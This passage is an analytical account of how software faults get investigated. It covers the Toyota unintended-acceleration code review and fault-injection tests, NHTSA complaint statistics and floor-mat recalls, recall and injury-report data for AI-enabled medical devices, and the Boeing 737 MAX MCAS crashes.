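The government presented the result much more simply. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) quotes Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." Michigan Public summed up NASA's explanation as driver error, but NASA had written that pressing the wrong pedal caused some cases and that nobody could accurately estimate how many.

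### What Barr's team found

The plaintiffs' experts started from NASA's work and had more time. Barr and his colleagues spent about 18 months with the code, and his report ran to some 800 pages. According to Safety Research & Strategies, guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out of the room, or wore a belt or watch.

Barr's central criticism concerned one of the 24 tasks, called Task X at the trial because the court kept its real name secret. Task X read the driver's demand, calculated the throttle angle and ran the cruise control. A separate motor control task then moved the valve to that angle. Task X also contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had counted, including the limp-home limits and the fuel cut at idle, and most trouble codes depended on it. If Task X stopped, the motor control task would keep holding the throttle at the last angle it had received. The accelerator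 pedal would do nothing, and the code meant to detect the problem would have stopped as well.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the plaintiffs' other software expert, testified that a safe design needs at least two fault containment regions, meaning parts of a system separated so that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other (*Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, District Court of Oklahoma County, 2013). He thought it pointless to rely on a processor to catch its own errors, because "once it has made a mistake, all bets are off." In railway signalling and aviation, two computers each read their own sensors, exchange the readings and shut down if they disagree. The Camry had two chips, but one converter turned the sensor voltages into numbers for both, and the fail-safes ran on the same processors as the calculations they were checking.

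Barr found that corrupted memory was one thing that could stop Task X. Toyota's programmers had kept second copies of many important numbers, but Barr found that they had not done so for the target throttle angle or the operating system's record of which tasks to run. The memory chip also had no hardware to correct flipped bits. If Task X stopped, nothing would replace a wrong angle, and the motor control task would respond to it as if the driver had pressed the pedal.

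A program can also corrupt its own memory. The processor uses a strip of memory called the stack to keep its place when one routine calls another. If the calls nest too deeply, the stack overflows and the program overwrites whatever lies beside it, which Barr's diagram shows to be the operating system's data. Toyota had told NASA that the software never used more than 41 percent of the 4,096 bytes set aside for the stack. Barr calculated 94 percent, which leaves about 250 bytes. Toyota's analysis had left out roughly 350 functions and the space that the operating system needs when it switches between tasks. Some of Toyota's routines were also recursive, meaning they called themselves, which makes the maximum depth hard to calculate. Their use of the stack came on top of the 94 percent. Barr's calculation shows a much thinner margin than NASA had understood, but it does not show that the stack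 overflowed.

The watchdog should have detected the death of any task, whatever the cause. In the Camry, a routine that the hardware calls at regular intervals reset the watchdog timer. This routine keeps running even when ordinary tasks have stopped, so it could keep resetting the timer after the throttle task had died. Barr judged that the design could never detect the death of most tasks. It also let an overloaded processor misbehave for up to 1.5 seconds, and the program discarded most of the operating system's error codes. Barr pointed out that the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog and that the cheaper Corolla checked its stack while running, so Toyota already had the necessary techniques.

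The last protection was the monitor chip, which the supplier Denso had programmed. Neither NASA nor Toyota had received its source code, but Barr's team reviewed it. They found that its three main checks were useless once Task X had died, because the checks had no independent information about what the driver wanted. Another check, "brake echo", could still act, but only when the driver pressed or released the brake. Barr argued that a simple rule would have been enough, under which the chip reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. At speed, a reset causes only a brief dip in engine revolutions. The chip already had the inputs and spare capacity for this, so he put the extra cost per car at zero.

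Barr and Koopman also criticised the quality of the code. It had more than 11,000 global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. Barr counted 81,514 violations of MISRA C, the car industry's voluntary rules for the C programming language. NASA had checked 35 of those rules and found 7,134 violations. A Toyota programmer had described the engine software as "spaghetti-like" in 2007, according to Safety Research & Strategies.

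Counts of rule violations are poor evidence about any particular failure. Koopman told the jury that 30 violations predict, on average, one major bug and three minor ones. By that ratio, Barr's count would mean about 2,700 major bugs, which is hard to believe of software that ran in many cars for years, mostly without incident. The violations are better evidence that Toyota did not enforce ordinary programming discipline. Barr found that the company had no system for tracking bugs and broke about a third of its own coding rules.

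### Stopping the tasks one at a time

Reading code shows what a program should do if a task dies, but engineers used fault injection to find out what a car actually does. They stopped a task by changing the bit that tells the operating system to run it, then watched the car. Middleboro Review says that Barr relied on tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place.

Barr's slides show two tests of what happens when Task X dies. In one, the engineers killed the task while the car was accelerating towards a cruise control setting of 68 mph. The car passed 68 mph and reached more than 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds. In the other, the car was travelling at about 45 mph with the brake lightly pressed when the task died. The accelerator pedal no longer had any effect, and again no safeguard acted for more than 30 seconds. The brake echo check stopped the engine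 only when the driver took his foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

The slides also list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died alone. The table groups them by result.

| What happened when the task died | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard reacted in at least one vehicle test | Wheel speed, crank speed, engine speed, spark on and spark off for each of four cylinders, "10°", duty solenoid, "30° low", idle | 15 |
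| A safeguard reacted only if the driver moved a pedal | Task X and "rcv b" (brake); motor control and "rcv a" (accelerator) | 4 |
| The engine stalled without any action by the driver | "Sigma", fuel injection, "30° med", "8 ms" | 4 |
| The watchdog reset the processor | "1 ms" | 1 |

Of the 24 task deaths, 15 went undetected at least once, and the watchdog caught only one. This is strong evidence that the watchdog was inadequate, but weaker evidence that undetected task deaths cause unintended acceleration. Eight of the 15 undetected tasks control the spark, and losing the spark in a cylinder should reduce engine power. Task X is not among the 15, because the brake echo check reacted to its death when the driver pressed or released the brake. The dangerous case requires Task X to die while the throttle is open and the driver neither presses nor releases the brake, so it is narrower than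 the table first suggests.

Barr argued that no test programme could cover the remaining possibilities. Each of the 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations, one of which is the healthy state with every task running. Testing the others at one a minute would take about 32 years for a single driving situation, and the speed, pedal positions and internal state of the software also vary. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it is weak evidence of danger, because most of the combinations require many tasks to die together. Only 24 involve a single death and 276 involve a pair, and an engineer could test all 300 in a week.

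### Why the two reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement goes back to what NASA had learned about the car. NASA's report lists error-correcting memory and second copies of critical variables among the Camry's protections. According to Barr, the main processor's memory had no error correction and some critical variables had no copy. Safety Research & Strategies reports that Toyota had told NASA in an email that the 2005 Camry had error correction. The 41 percent figure for the stack also came from Toyota. None of this proves that anyone meant to deceive NASA. Toyota did not hold the code for its own monitor chip, and it may well have been mistaken about other details. But a reviewer who accepts the manufacturer's description of a protection will not look for the failures it is supposed to prevent.

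NASA had already described almost the same failure that Barr later did. One row in its table of failure modes begins with a single corrupted value in memory. That could cause a runaway without a trace only if the memory hardware reported no error, the fuel cut stayed inactive, the watchdog kept receiving its signal, and the monitor chip did not detect the problem. Barr argued that the Camry met every condition. The memory had no error detection, the fuel cut was inside Task X, and neither the watchdog nor the monitor chip was designed to detect that Task X had died.

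NASA also had less time and a narrower task. It excluded faults that depend on timing margins and could not observe the control unit's internal behavior during tests. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to NASA's report, has a section on timing analysis that remained to be done. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, also attributes the gaps to a tight schedule and limited information.

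The two teams also used different standards of proof. NASA counted something as a finding only if vehicle tests confirmed it and evidence from the field supported it, such as complaints, warranty records or a damaged part. A software failure that leaves no physical trace can hardly meet that standard. A civil court requires only that an explanation be more likely than not. It was therefore reasonable for NASA to report no proof of a software cause and for Barr to report a design that would permit one. After the trial, though, Barr went further and claimed that NASA had been unable to find the specific defects that caused unintended acceleration but "We did", as quoted in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

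### From a weak design to one crash

The plaintiffs were paying Barr, and Koopman also testified for them. That is a reason for care, but less so for claims about what a program contains, because Toyota had the same code and its own expert. By Barr's account, that expert never answered most of his chapters, including those on the watchdog and the stack. In a separate federal case, Toyota asked the judge to strike Barr's report, arguing that it introduced a new theory of the defect too late (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*). The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than payment, because independent engineers can read the redacted testimony and slides but cannot check Barr's description against the code.

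The more serious objection is that the engineers put the fault into the car themselves. At Tyler, Fritz Hager reproduced the Therac-25 overdose by typing what the operator had typed, so his test showed both that the failure could happen and what had triggered it. Nobody has made a Camry's Task X die by driving the car. The chance of a runaway on a given trip is the chance that something kills the task, multiplied by the chance that no safeguard then acts. Fault injection measures only the second. Bit flips do occur in service, and Airbus suspected one in a 2025 airliner incident, but neither team measured how often anything killed Task X on the road. Barr said that the Camry's code had several kinds of bug that can corrupt memory, including race conditions, but acknowledged that he could not say with certainty which defect had acted in Bookout's car.

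Soon after the verdict, engineers on a system safety mailing list argued about whether the software faults Barr found had caused the crash. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013), Heath Raftery, who worked on safety-critical mining equipment and had skimmed the transcript, wrote that he thought Barr had shown the code was poor but was unconvinced that it had anything to do with the crash. Peter Ladkin replied that fault injection had proved such failures were possible, and asked how anyone could show that one had not happened that day. Raftery conceded that nobody could show this definitively, but said he would have asked whether the evidence from the road matched the failure Barr had demonstrated, and whether the cruise control was even on, since few drivers would use it while leaving a highway.

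The order of events makes it harder for Barr to explain an open throttle during braking. A driver who brakes has normally just taken her foot off the accelerator. Task X recalculated the throttle angle every 8 milliseconds, so it would have closed the throttle before her foot reached the brake. If the task died after that, the throttle should have stayed closed. If it died earlier, with her foot still on the accelerator, then pressing the brake should have triggered the brake echo check. An open throttle therefore requires another cause, such as active cruise control or a second corrupted value that changed the target angle. Barr's answer was that corruption spreads "like ricocheting bullets", so one event could stop the task and also open the throttle. He also thought the brake echo check was not fully reliable. Both claims could be true, but his slides describe no test in which a single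 corruption stopped the task and opened the throttle.

Koopman's best argument concerned the whole fleet. He testified that, with millions of cars on the road, a system with a single point of failure "will find a way to fail that you didn't think of". Even a very rare fault will probably occur in some of those cars. This supports the claim that a Camry somewhere has accelerated out of control because of its software, and gives a manufacturer ample reason to change the design. It is much weaker evidence that this happened to Jean Bookout's Camry.

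Barr reasoned by elimination about Bookout's crash. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem, photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and another expert calculated that the car would have stopped sooner with the throttle closed. But we would expect the same findings if Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The engine ran normally afterwards, which fits both pedal error and a software fault, because restarting the car erases any trace of a dead task. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the verdict rested partly on the skid marks. The parking brake made those marks, so they show that Bookout was trying to stop but not which pedal her foot was on. The evidence that best separates the two explanations is an eyewitness account, which Barr cited, of an alert driver using the brakes.

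Code review and fault injection therefore made a software failure credible in this case, although LaHood had ruled one out. They also identified protections that Toyota could have added cheaply. One was a brake override, which the 2005 Camry lacked and which NASA had favoured for different reasons. When the driver brakes, an override closes the throttle whether a floor mat, a sticking pedal or a program has opened it, so it works even if the cause is unknown. It does not help a driver who is pressing the wrong pedal. To tell whether a software task had died or the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake, the investigators needed a record from the car of what the pedals and the software were doing, but the 2005 Camry stored no data from before a crash.

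## Complaints, injury reports and recalls: from car throttles to AI-enabled medical devices

Drivers can describe what happened even when their car keeps no record, and thousands of Toyota owners did so in complaints to NHTSA. The agency accepts complaints online, by phone and by mail, and its staff read each one as it arrives, looking for signs of a defect. The system needs no equipment in the car and is open to every owner. But much of the information about an event on the road is lost by the time it is counted in a report, and the same happens when hospitals and manufacturers report injuries from medical devices.

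### How a driver's account becomes a statistic

Between January 2000 and early March 2010, NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about defects of all kinds. The complaint form had no code for unintended acceleration, so owners picked the part they thought was at fault. A driver whose car had surged might pick speed control, the engine or the brakes. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), staff therefore searched the written accounts for words such as "surge", "lunge" and "takes off", then read the resulting 19,269 complaints by hand. In 11,454 of them, the driver seemed to be alleging unintended acceleration. Of these, 9,701 involved vehicles from model years 1998 to 2010, including 3,054 Toyotas. NASA, working from the same complaints, counted 9,698 rather than 9,701.

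Other searches of the database produced different totals. NPR reporters analysed about 15,000 complaints from the previous decade for *Unintended Acceleration Not Limited To Toyotas* (2010), some about cars as old as the 1990 model year, and found high rates for some Volkswagens, Volvos and Hondas. According to the National Research Council, the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 13,778 complaints for 2002 to 2009 using a text search, without anyone reading the results. NHTSA tested its own word search by looking at Camry complaints that owners had filed under speed control. It found 146 genuine allegations beyond the 958 it already had, so the word search had missed about one in eight.

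Far more events probably never reach the database. NASA's team reasoned that a driver who regains control is less likely to complain than one who crashes, and that even a driver who crashes may not know that the complaint system exists. Other sources also miss events, because police and insurers record only crashes and warranty records usually stop when the warranty runs out, after about three years. NASA thought that the true number of events across all makes might be in the thousands each year, but saw no way to calculate it from the complaints.

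The complaints also contain only what the driver perceived. NHTSA could work out the car's speed at the start of the event in 5,512 of the 9,701 cases. In 69 percent of these, the car had been stationary or moving at less than 15 mph, often in a car park, and many drivers said the brakes had done nothing. In tests, Camry brakes could overcome the engine even at full throttle, which supported NHTSA's usual conclusion that such drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The reasoning is good, but it means the agency interpreted many complaints as evidence of a pedal error that their writers explicitly denied.

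### What publicity does to the numbers

NHTSA received about 38,000 complaints of all kinds in 2009 and more than 65,000 in 2010. During those two years, a fatal crash occurred near San Diego, Toyota issued two large recalls and Congress held a series of hearings. Of the complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas, 71 percent arrived after the company announced its floor-mat recall in October 2009, and 43 percent arrived in February and March 2010 alone. These complaints had also jumped in March 2004, after news that NHTSA was investigating the Camry's throttle. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose at the same times.

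Much of the increase was a backlog of older events. Over the decade, owners filed 64 percent of their complaints within a month of the event. In early 2010, only 42 percent of complaints about unintended acceleration were filed that soon, and about a quarter concerned events more than a year old. Reports of deaths changed even more. In the nearly ten years before the October recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal events in Toyotas. In the five months after it, 39 more arrived, half of them about events more than two years old. By the end of 2010 the total was 75, and 22 of these complaints involved cars with no electronic throttle.

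NASA suggested that people report more after news coverage because they learn that the complaint system exists, reconsider an event they had dismissed as trivial, or hope for money. None of these makes the car more dangerous, so a sudden rise in complaints is weak evidence of a new defect. But many of the late complaints presumably describe real events that were missing from the database before the coverage.

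### Five complaints about floor mats

Complaints did lead investigators to one cause of unintended acceleration. According to the National Research Council, in 2007 NHTSA's analysts noticed five complaints about two Toyota models, recent Camrys and the Lexus ES 350. These cars had kept accelerating at high speed, often for a long time, whereas most complaints described a few seconds of acceleration in a car park. The drivers said the pedal had not come back up when they released it. Inspectors found that owners had put a loose rubber mat on top of the carpeted one, and that the rubber mat's raised edge could trap the pedal.

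NHTSA then sent a questionnaire to more than 1,800 ES 350 owners, and about 600 replied. Ten percent of them said they had experienced unintended acceleration, and 6 percent said a mat had sometimes interfered with the pedal. So roughly 60 owners in this small group reported an event, compared with the five complaints that had started the inquiry. Owners who had trouble were probably more likely to reply, and some may have meant a mild surge, but the survey suggests that well under one event in ten had reached the database.

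Toyota replaced the mats and warned owners. In August 2009, an ES 350 on loan from a dealer crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Someone had fitted a mat made for a different model, and it had trapped the pedal. Toyota then reshaped the pedals and added a brake override to the recalled cars with push-button ignition. NHTSA eventually confirmed a trapped pedal in one other fatal crash, and nobody had filed a complaint about that crash.

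Five complaints were enough in 2007 because they described something unusual and inspectors had an object to find. A high rate of ordinary-looking complaints is much harder to interpret. In the 1980s, NHTSA calculated a rate of 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 Audi 5000s produced, compared with an average of 28 for all cars. Television coverage had raised the figure, but the rate stayed high even after recalls to fix the pedals and mats. Government investigators found no combination of faults that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at once without leaving a trace, so they concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal.

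They also suspected that the car was partly responsible. The pedals and seat were unlike those of comparable American cars, and a defective electronic idle stabiliser, which regulated the engine's speed at rest, sometimes made the engine surge. The surge was too weak to explain the crashes, but it may have startled some drivers into stamping on the wrong pedal. Because the surging was intermittent, tests before sale and inspections after crashes could both have missed it. NHTSA's engineers raised a similar possibility about the 2002 Camry. Its electronic accelerator and its brake took fairly similar effort to press, which might make them harder to tell apart by feel. In such cases, a fault or design choice in the electronics can contribute to a crash that investigators correctly attribute to pedal error.

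### An argument about 305 complaints and 249 repairs

NASA also used the complaints to test whether paired faults in the pedal sensors had caused the runaways. Single faults, which usually store a trouble code, should be far more common than matching pairs. So if pairs had caused the runaways, Toyota's warranty records should contain many more repairs for single faults than there were complaints about large, hard-to-control accelerations. For Camrys with less than 36,000 miles, the nominal warranty limit, NASA counted 305 such complaints and 249 repairs to pedals with relevant codes. It concluded that the records did not support an electronic cause.

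Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of Toyota, commissioned a reanalysis from Quality Control Systems Corp. In *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), the firm objected that nobody knew what fraction of events led to a complaint or what fraction of single faults led to a repair. A driver whose car loses power and recovers after a restart may never visit a dealer. In one Toyota document on the Prius, the firm found 29 warranty claims about a dead accelerator pedal for which Toyota had no repair to offer. It also noted that under NASA's rule each new complaint counted against an electronic cause, and that 57 fewer complaints would have reversed the result of the comparison.

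Some classifications also looked wrong. NASA and NHTSA had put complaints in the group with degraded braking although the drivers said the brakes had stopped the car. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not check how common this was. It could not have repeated the original count, because NHTSA had not kept a list of the complaints behind several of its tables and the database had since changed. The warranty data came from Exponent, a firm Toyota had hired as an expert for its lawsuits, and NHTSA kept the data confidential.

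The critics were right that outsiders should be able to check a result this important, and that comparing 305 with 249 is fragile when both are unknown fractions of the real numbers. Their point about each complaint counting against the electronics is less persuasive. If drivers reported only one event in ten, there would be ten times as many double faults to explain, and the shortage of single-fault repairs would be even greater. But the comparison tests only whether double sensor faults caused most of the complaints. If they had caused five of the 305, the repair records would look normal. The comparison also cannot detect the software failure that Barr described, since a dead task would leave no trouble code and so no warranty claim.

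Complaints did lead to one piece of physical evidence, the pedal with the tin whisker. It came from one of four cars that NHTSA's staff chose because the drivers' descriptions fitted a single sensor fault.

### How long a rare defect takes to show

NASA also checked whether complaints rose when Toyota replaced the throttle cable with electronics. They rose slightly for some models and fell for others. Comparing one manufacturer's cars is more informative than using a raw total, but a simple calculation shows how much the comparison could miss. Its numbers are all assumed, although the background rate matches NASA's estimate of one complaint per 100,000 vehicles a year.

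Suppose a manufacturer has 400,000 cars of one model on the road, and pedal errors, floor mats and other familiar causes produce 4 complaints a year. If drivers report one event in ten, there are actually 40 events a year. A software defect that caused 4 more events a year would increase the total by 10 percent and add 0.4 complaints a year.

The number of complaints also varies by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation, or typical variation, is the square root of the expected number. Analysts often start to take notice when a count is two standard deviations above the expected number. After *T* years, the familiar causes will have produced about 4*T* complaints, with a standard deviation of 2√*T*, and the defect will have added 0.4*T*. The excess reaches two standard deviations when 0.4*T* = 4√*T*, or after 100 years. By then the familiar causes would have produced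 about 400 complaints, give or take 20, and the defect 40, but the cars would have been scrapped decades earlier.

The wait depends on what someone records:

| What someone records | Background per year | Added by the defect per year | Time to a clear excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, with one event in ten reported | 4 | 0.4 | About 100 years |
| Every event, without its cause | 40 | 4 | About 10 years |
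| Every event, with software faults separated from pedal errors | Close to 0 | 4 | Months |

In the last case, there are almost no background events to obscure the defect. The first software event would come after about three months on average, and the chance of waiting more than a year is under 2 percent. The five complaints of 2007 were similar, because the drivers' descriptions distinguished the trapped pedals from the parking accidents.

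In general, the number of years before a defect shows in complaints is *T* = 4*b* / (*r d*²), where *b* is the true number of background events a year, *d* the number that the defect adds and *r* the share that drivers report. A defect ten times as frequent would therefore show after a single year, and regulators do catch defects of that kind. With ten times as many cars on the road, the original defect would show after about 10 years. If news coverage led drivers to report one event in five, complaints would rise from 4 a year to 8, ten times the increase that the defect would cause.

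Even these waiting times are optimistic, because an excess of two standard deviations occurs by chance about once in 40 comparisons. An agency that monitors hundreds of models would have to require stronger evidence or investigate many false alarms. Requiring three standard deviations would lengthen the 100-year wait to 225 years.

### Infusion pumps

Software defects in medical devices have sometimes been common enough to show up in field reports. The best-known example is infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. When the FDA launched a pump safety initiative in April 2010, it attributed many of the problems to poor design, including software defects. Some pumps gave false alarms or failed to sound an alarm when there was a problem. Others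 registered a single key press as several, which could multiply the dose.

A nurse can notice that a pump is running too fast, and hospitals use pumps constantly, so reports accumulate quickly. Few AI-enabled devices are used that often or fail that visibly, and a trained model's mistakes usually look like its normal output.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Two recent studies counted how often manufacturers recalled devices on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled products. In both studies, a recall may be a correction, such as a software update, rather than removal of the device from hospitals.

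Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the list to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 to see whether recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or patient data. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, asked a similar question about the time from authorisation to recall, up to August 2024. They took their recall data from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), and added injury reports from the FDA and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

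| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on the list | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Recall rate 1.39 times as high when information was missing (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

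Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single device could account for several of the 182. The share of events within a year was about twice the rate for comparable devices in general, but this could mislead because many AI devices are new and have not had time for a late recall. In a separate estimate that allows for this, 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three and 8.2 percent within five. The risk was therefore highest in the first year and fell afterwards, which supports the finding of early recalls. That pattern suggests faults that were present at launch, though manufacturers may also watch a new product more closely.

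The link between clinical evidence and recalls is plausible but less certain. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for how many units each company had sold. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices and accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors press such companies to launch early. A simpler explanation is that large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to run a recall.

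Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw numbers. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. In their full model the difference shrank, and the interval for missing information ran from a slightly lower risk to more than three times the risk. They treated a factor as relevant if the probability of an effect in one direction was at least 80 percent, which is a lenient test. Many of their estimates are based on only a few recalls. For a device with reported problems in use, a European safety notice and no clinical study, they estimated a 49 percent chance of recall within a year, with an interval from 10 to 98 percent.

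The clearest factor in recalls was whether a device included hardware. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate about 4.5 times that of software alone, and they accounted for 29 of the 43 recalls. Some of those recalls may have had nothing to do with a trained model. The link between safety notices and recalls, another of the study's stronger results, is partly circular, since a manufacturer that corrects a fault in Europe will often recall the same device in the United States.

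Recall records rarely show what went wrong inside the device. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted recalls of AI-enabled devices by root cause and found that "device design" and "software design" made up half. These labels come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations, and "software design" does not show whether the trained model or the ordinary code around it failed.

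A recall also happens only after somebody notices a problem, so a device that has never been recalled may work well, or nobody may have checked it. Companies can often correct a model with a software update, and Lee and colleagues could not count updates that companies did not label as recalls.

### What the injury reports leave out

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain harmful events involving medical devices, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA stores the reports in a database called MAUDE.

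Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports about 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023, about as many as infusion pumps generated in a month. Nearly two-thirds concerned two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter. They warned against concluding that these two were worse than the rest, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and the database does not show how often people use each device.

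The reports often lacked basic facts, more so than reports about other devices. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73 percent did not show whether the reporter was a health professional (43 percent for devices in general), and 32 percent had no date (22 percent for devices in general). Location matters particularly for a trained model because its accuracy can differ between hospitals. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to their text, the device was not responsible in either case.

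The categories are a deeper problem because the typical failures of a model do not fit easily under "malfunction". Babic and colleagues list drift, poor results in a new population and bias against one group, among others. Suppose a model for reading scans used to miss 5 percent of tumours and now misses 10 percent. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary miss, so no single doctor has a reason to report one. The failure shows only in the miss rate, which nobody can calculate from reports about individual patients.

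Even finding the right reports is laborious. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) searched several regulators' databases and found that the standard device codes do not identify AI products. The search required screening entries by hand, which automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace.

Ren and colleagues found neither an FDA injury report nor a European safety notice for 826 of their 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. Searches by product name will have missed some entries, but the faults behind about half of the recalls appear to have come to light in some other way, perhaps through the manufacturer's own tests or a customer's call.

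### A surgical navigator before and after AI

In February 2026, Reuters reported on the TruDi navigation system, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving TruDi before its maker added AI to the software, and at least 100 afterwards. Patients had sued, and the cases were pending. The maker denied any causal link between the AI and the injuries.

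The number of reports rose at least twelvefold, but nobody has published a count of the operations in which surgeons used each version. If they used the AI version in twelve times as many operations, the rate of reports did not change, but if they used it in twice as many, the rate rose about sixfold. Surgeons and patients may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew the product contained AI. If most events went unreported both before and after the AI was added, the real number of failures is higher than either count. These figures are not enough to determine whether the AI has a serious defect.

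Even without a denominator, report counts can show that a type of failure occurs, provided that someone verifies at least one report. A cluster of similar reports can also give investigators a reason to examine the device, which is how NHTSA came to inspect floor mats. A low count cannot show that a device is safe, because people may not have noticed or reported its failures.

Analysts can also compare the shares of different types of report, which does not require a count of uses. Suppose 10 percent of reports about an older version described a wrongly displayed instrument position, compared with 60 percent for the new version. Greater use would raise the number of reports of every type but should leave their shares about the same, so a shift that large would be a reason to suspect the new software. There were only eight TruDi reports from before the change, so each accounts for more than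 12 percentage points, and the method could reveal only a drastic shift. To establish what happened in a particular operation, investigators would need to know where the instrument was and where the screen showed it at that moment.

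## Recorders and logs: aircraft, crashed cars and the power industry

Investigators of airline accidents can usually recover a record of what the instruments showed and what the machine did, which the TruDi cases lack. A flight data recorder, built to survive a crash, stores sensor readings, the pilots' control movements and many of the flight computers' commands for at least the last 25 flight hours. Many cars now save a few seconds of data around a collision, and power companies log measurements and alarms from their equipment. With good recordings, investigators have traced hidden faults within days. But a recording contains only what somebody decided to store, and finding the cause does not always prevent the next accident.

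### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and placed them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, it added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer. When the wing met the oncoming air at too large an angle, called the angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

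According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of their manuals but still expected them to cope with a malfunction. US guidance assumes that a pilot responds to this kind of failure within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

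On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots struggled until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log, including disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stabiliser's movements or the switches that had stopped them.

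A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The flight data recorder had stored the whole previous flight, including the moment when the earlier crew regained control, but airlines do not normally read a recorder overnight after a safe landing. The new crew had only the written log, which did not say how the earlier crew had regained control.

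Divers recovered the recorder three days after the crash. The Indonesian investigators' preliminary report showed that the two sensors' readings were about 20 degrees apart and that the pilots had tried to reverse repeated automatic nose-down commands. The recorder stored readings from both sensors although MCAS used only one, so investigators could immediately see a disagreement that MCAS did not check for. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a stabiliser that moved by itself. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing first named in a message to airlines a few days later.

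On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. According to the Ethiopian investigators, this crew did use the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, and when they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Data from the Lion Air recorder had revealed the mechanism within days of that crash, but the interim remedy still relied on pilots to diagnose the fault in seconds amid many other warnings.

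After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, a decision the House committee condemned.

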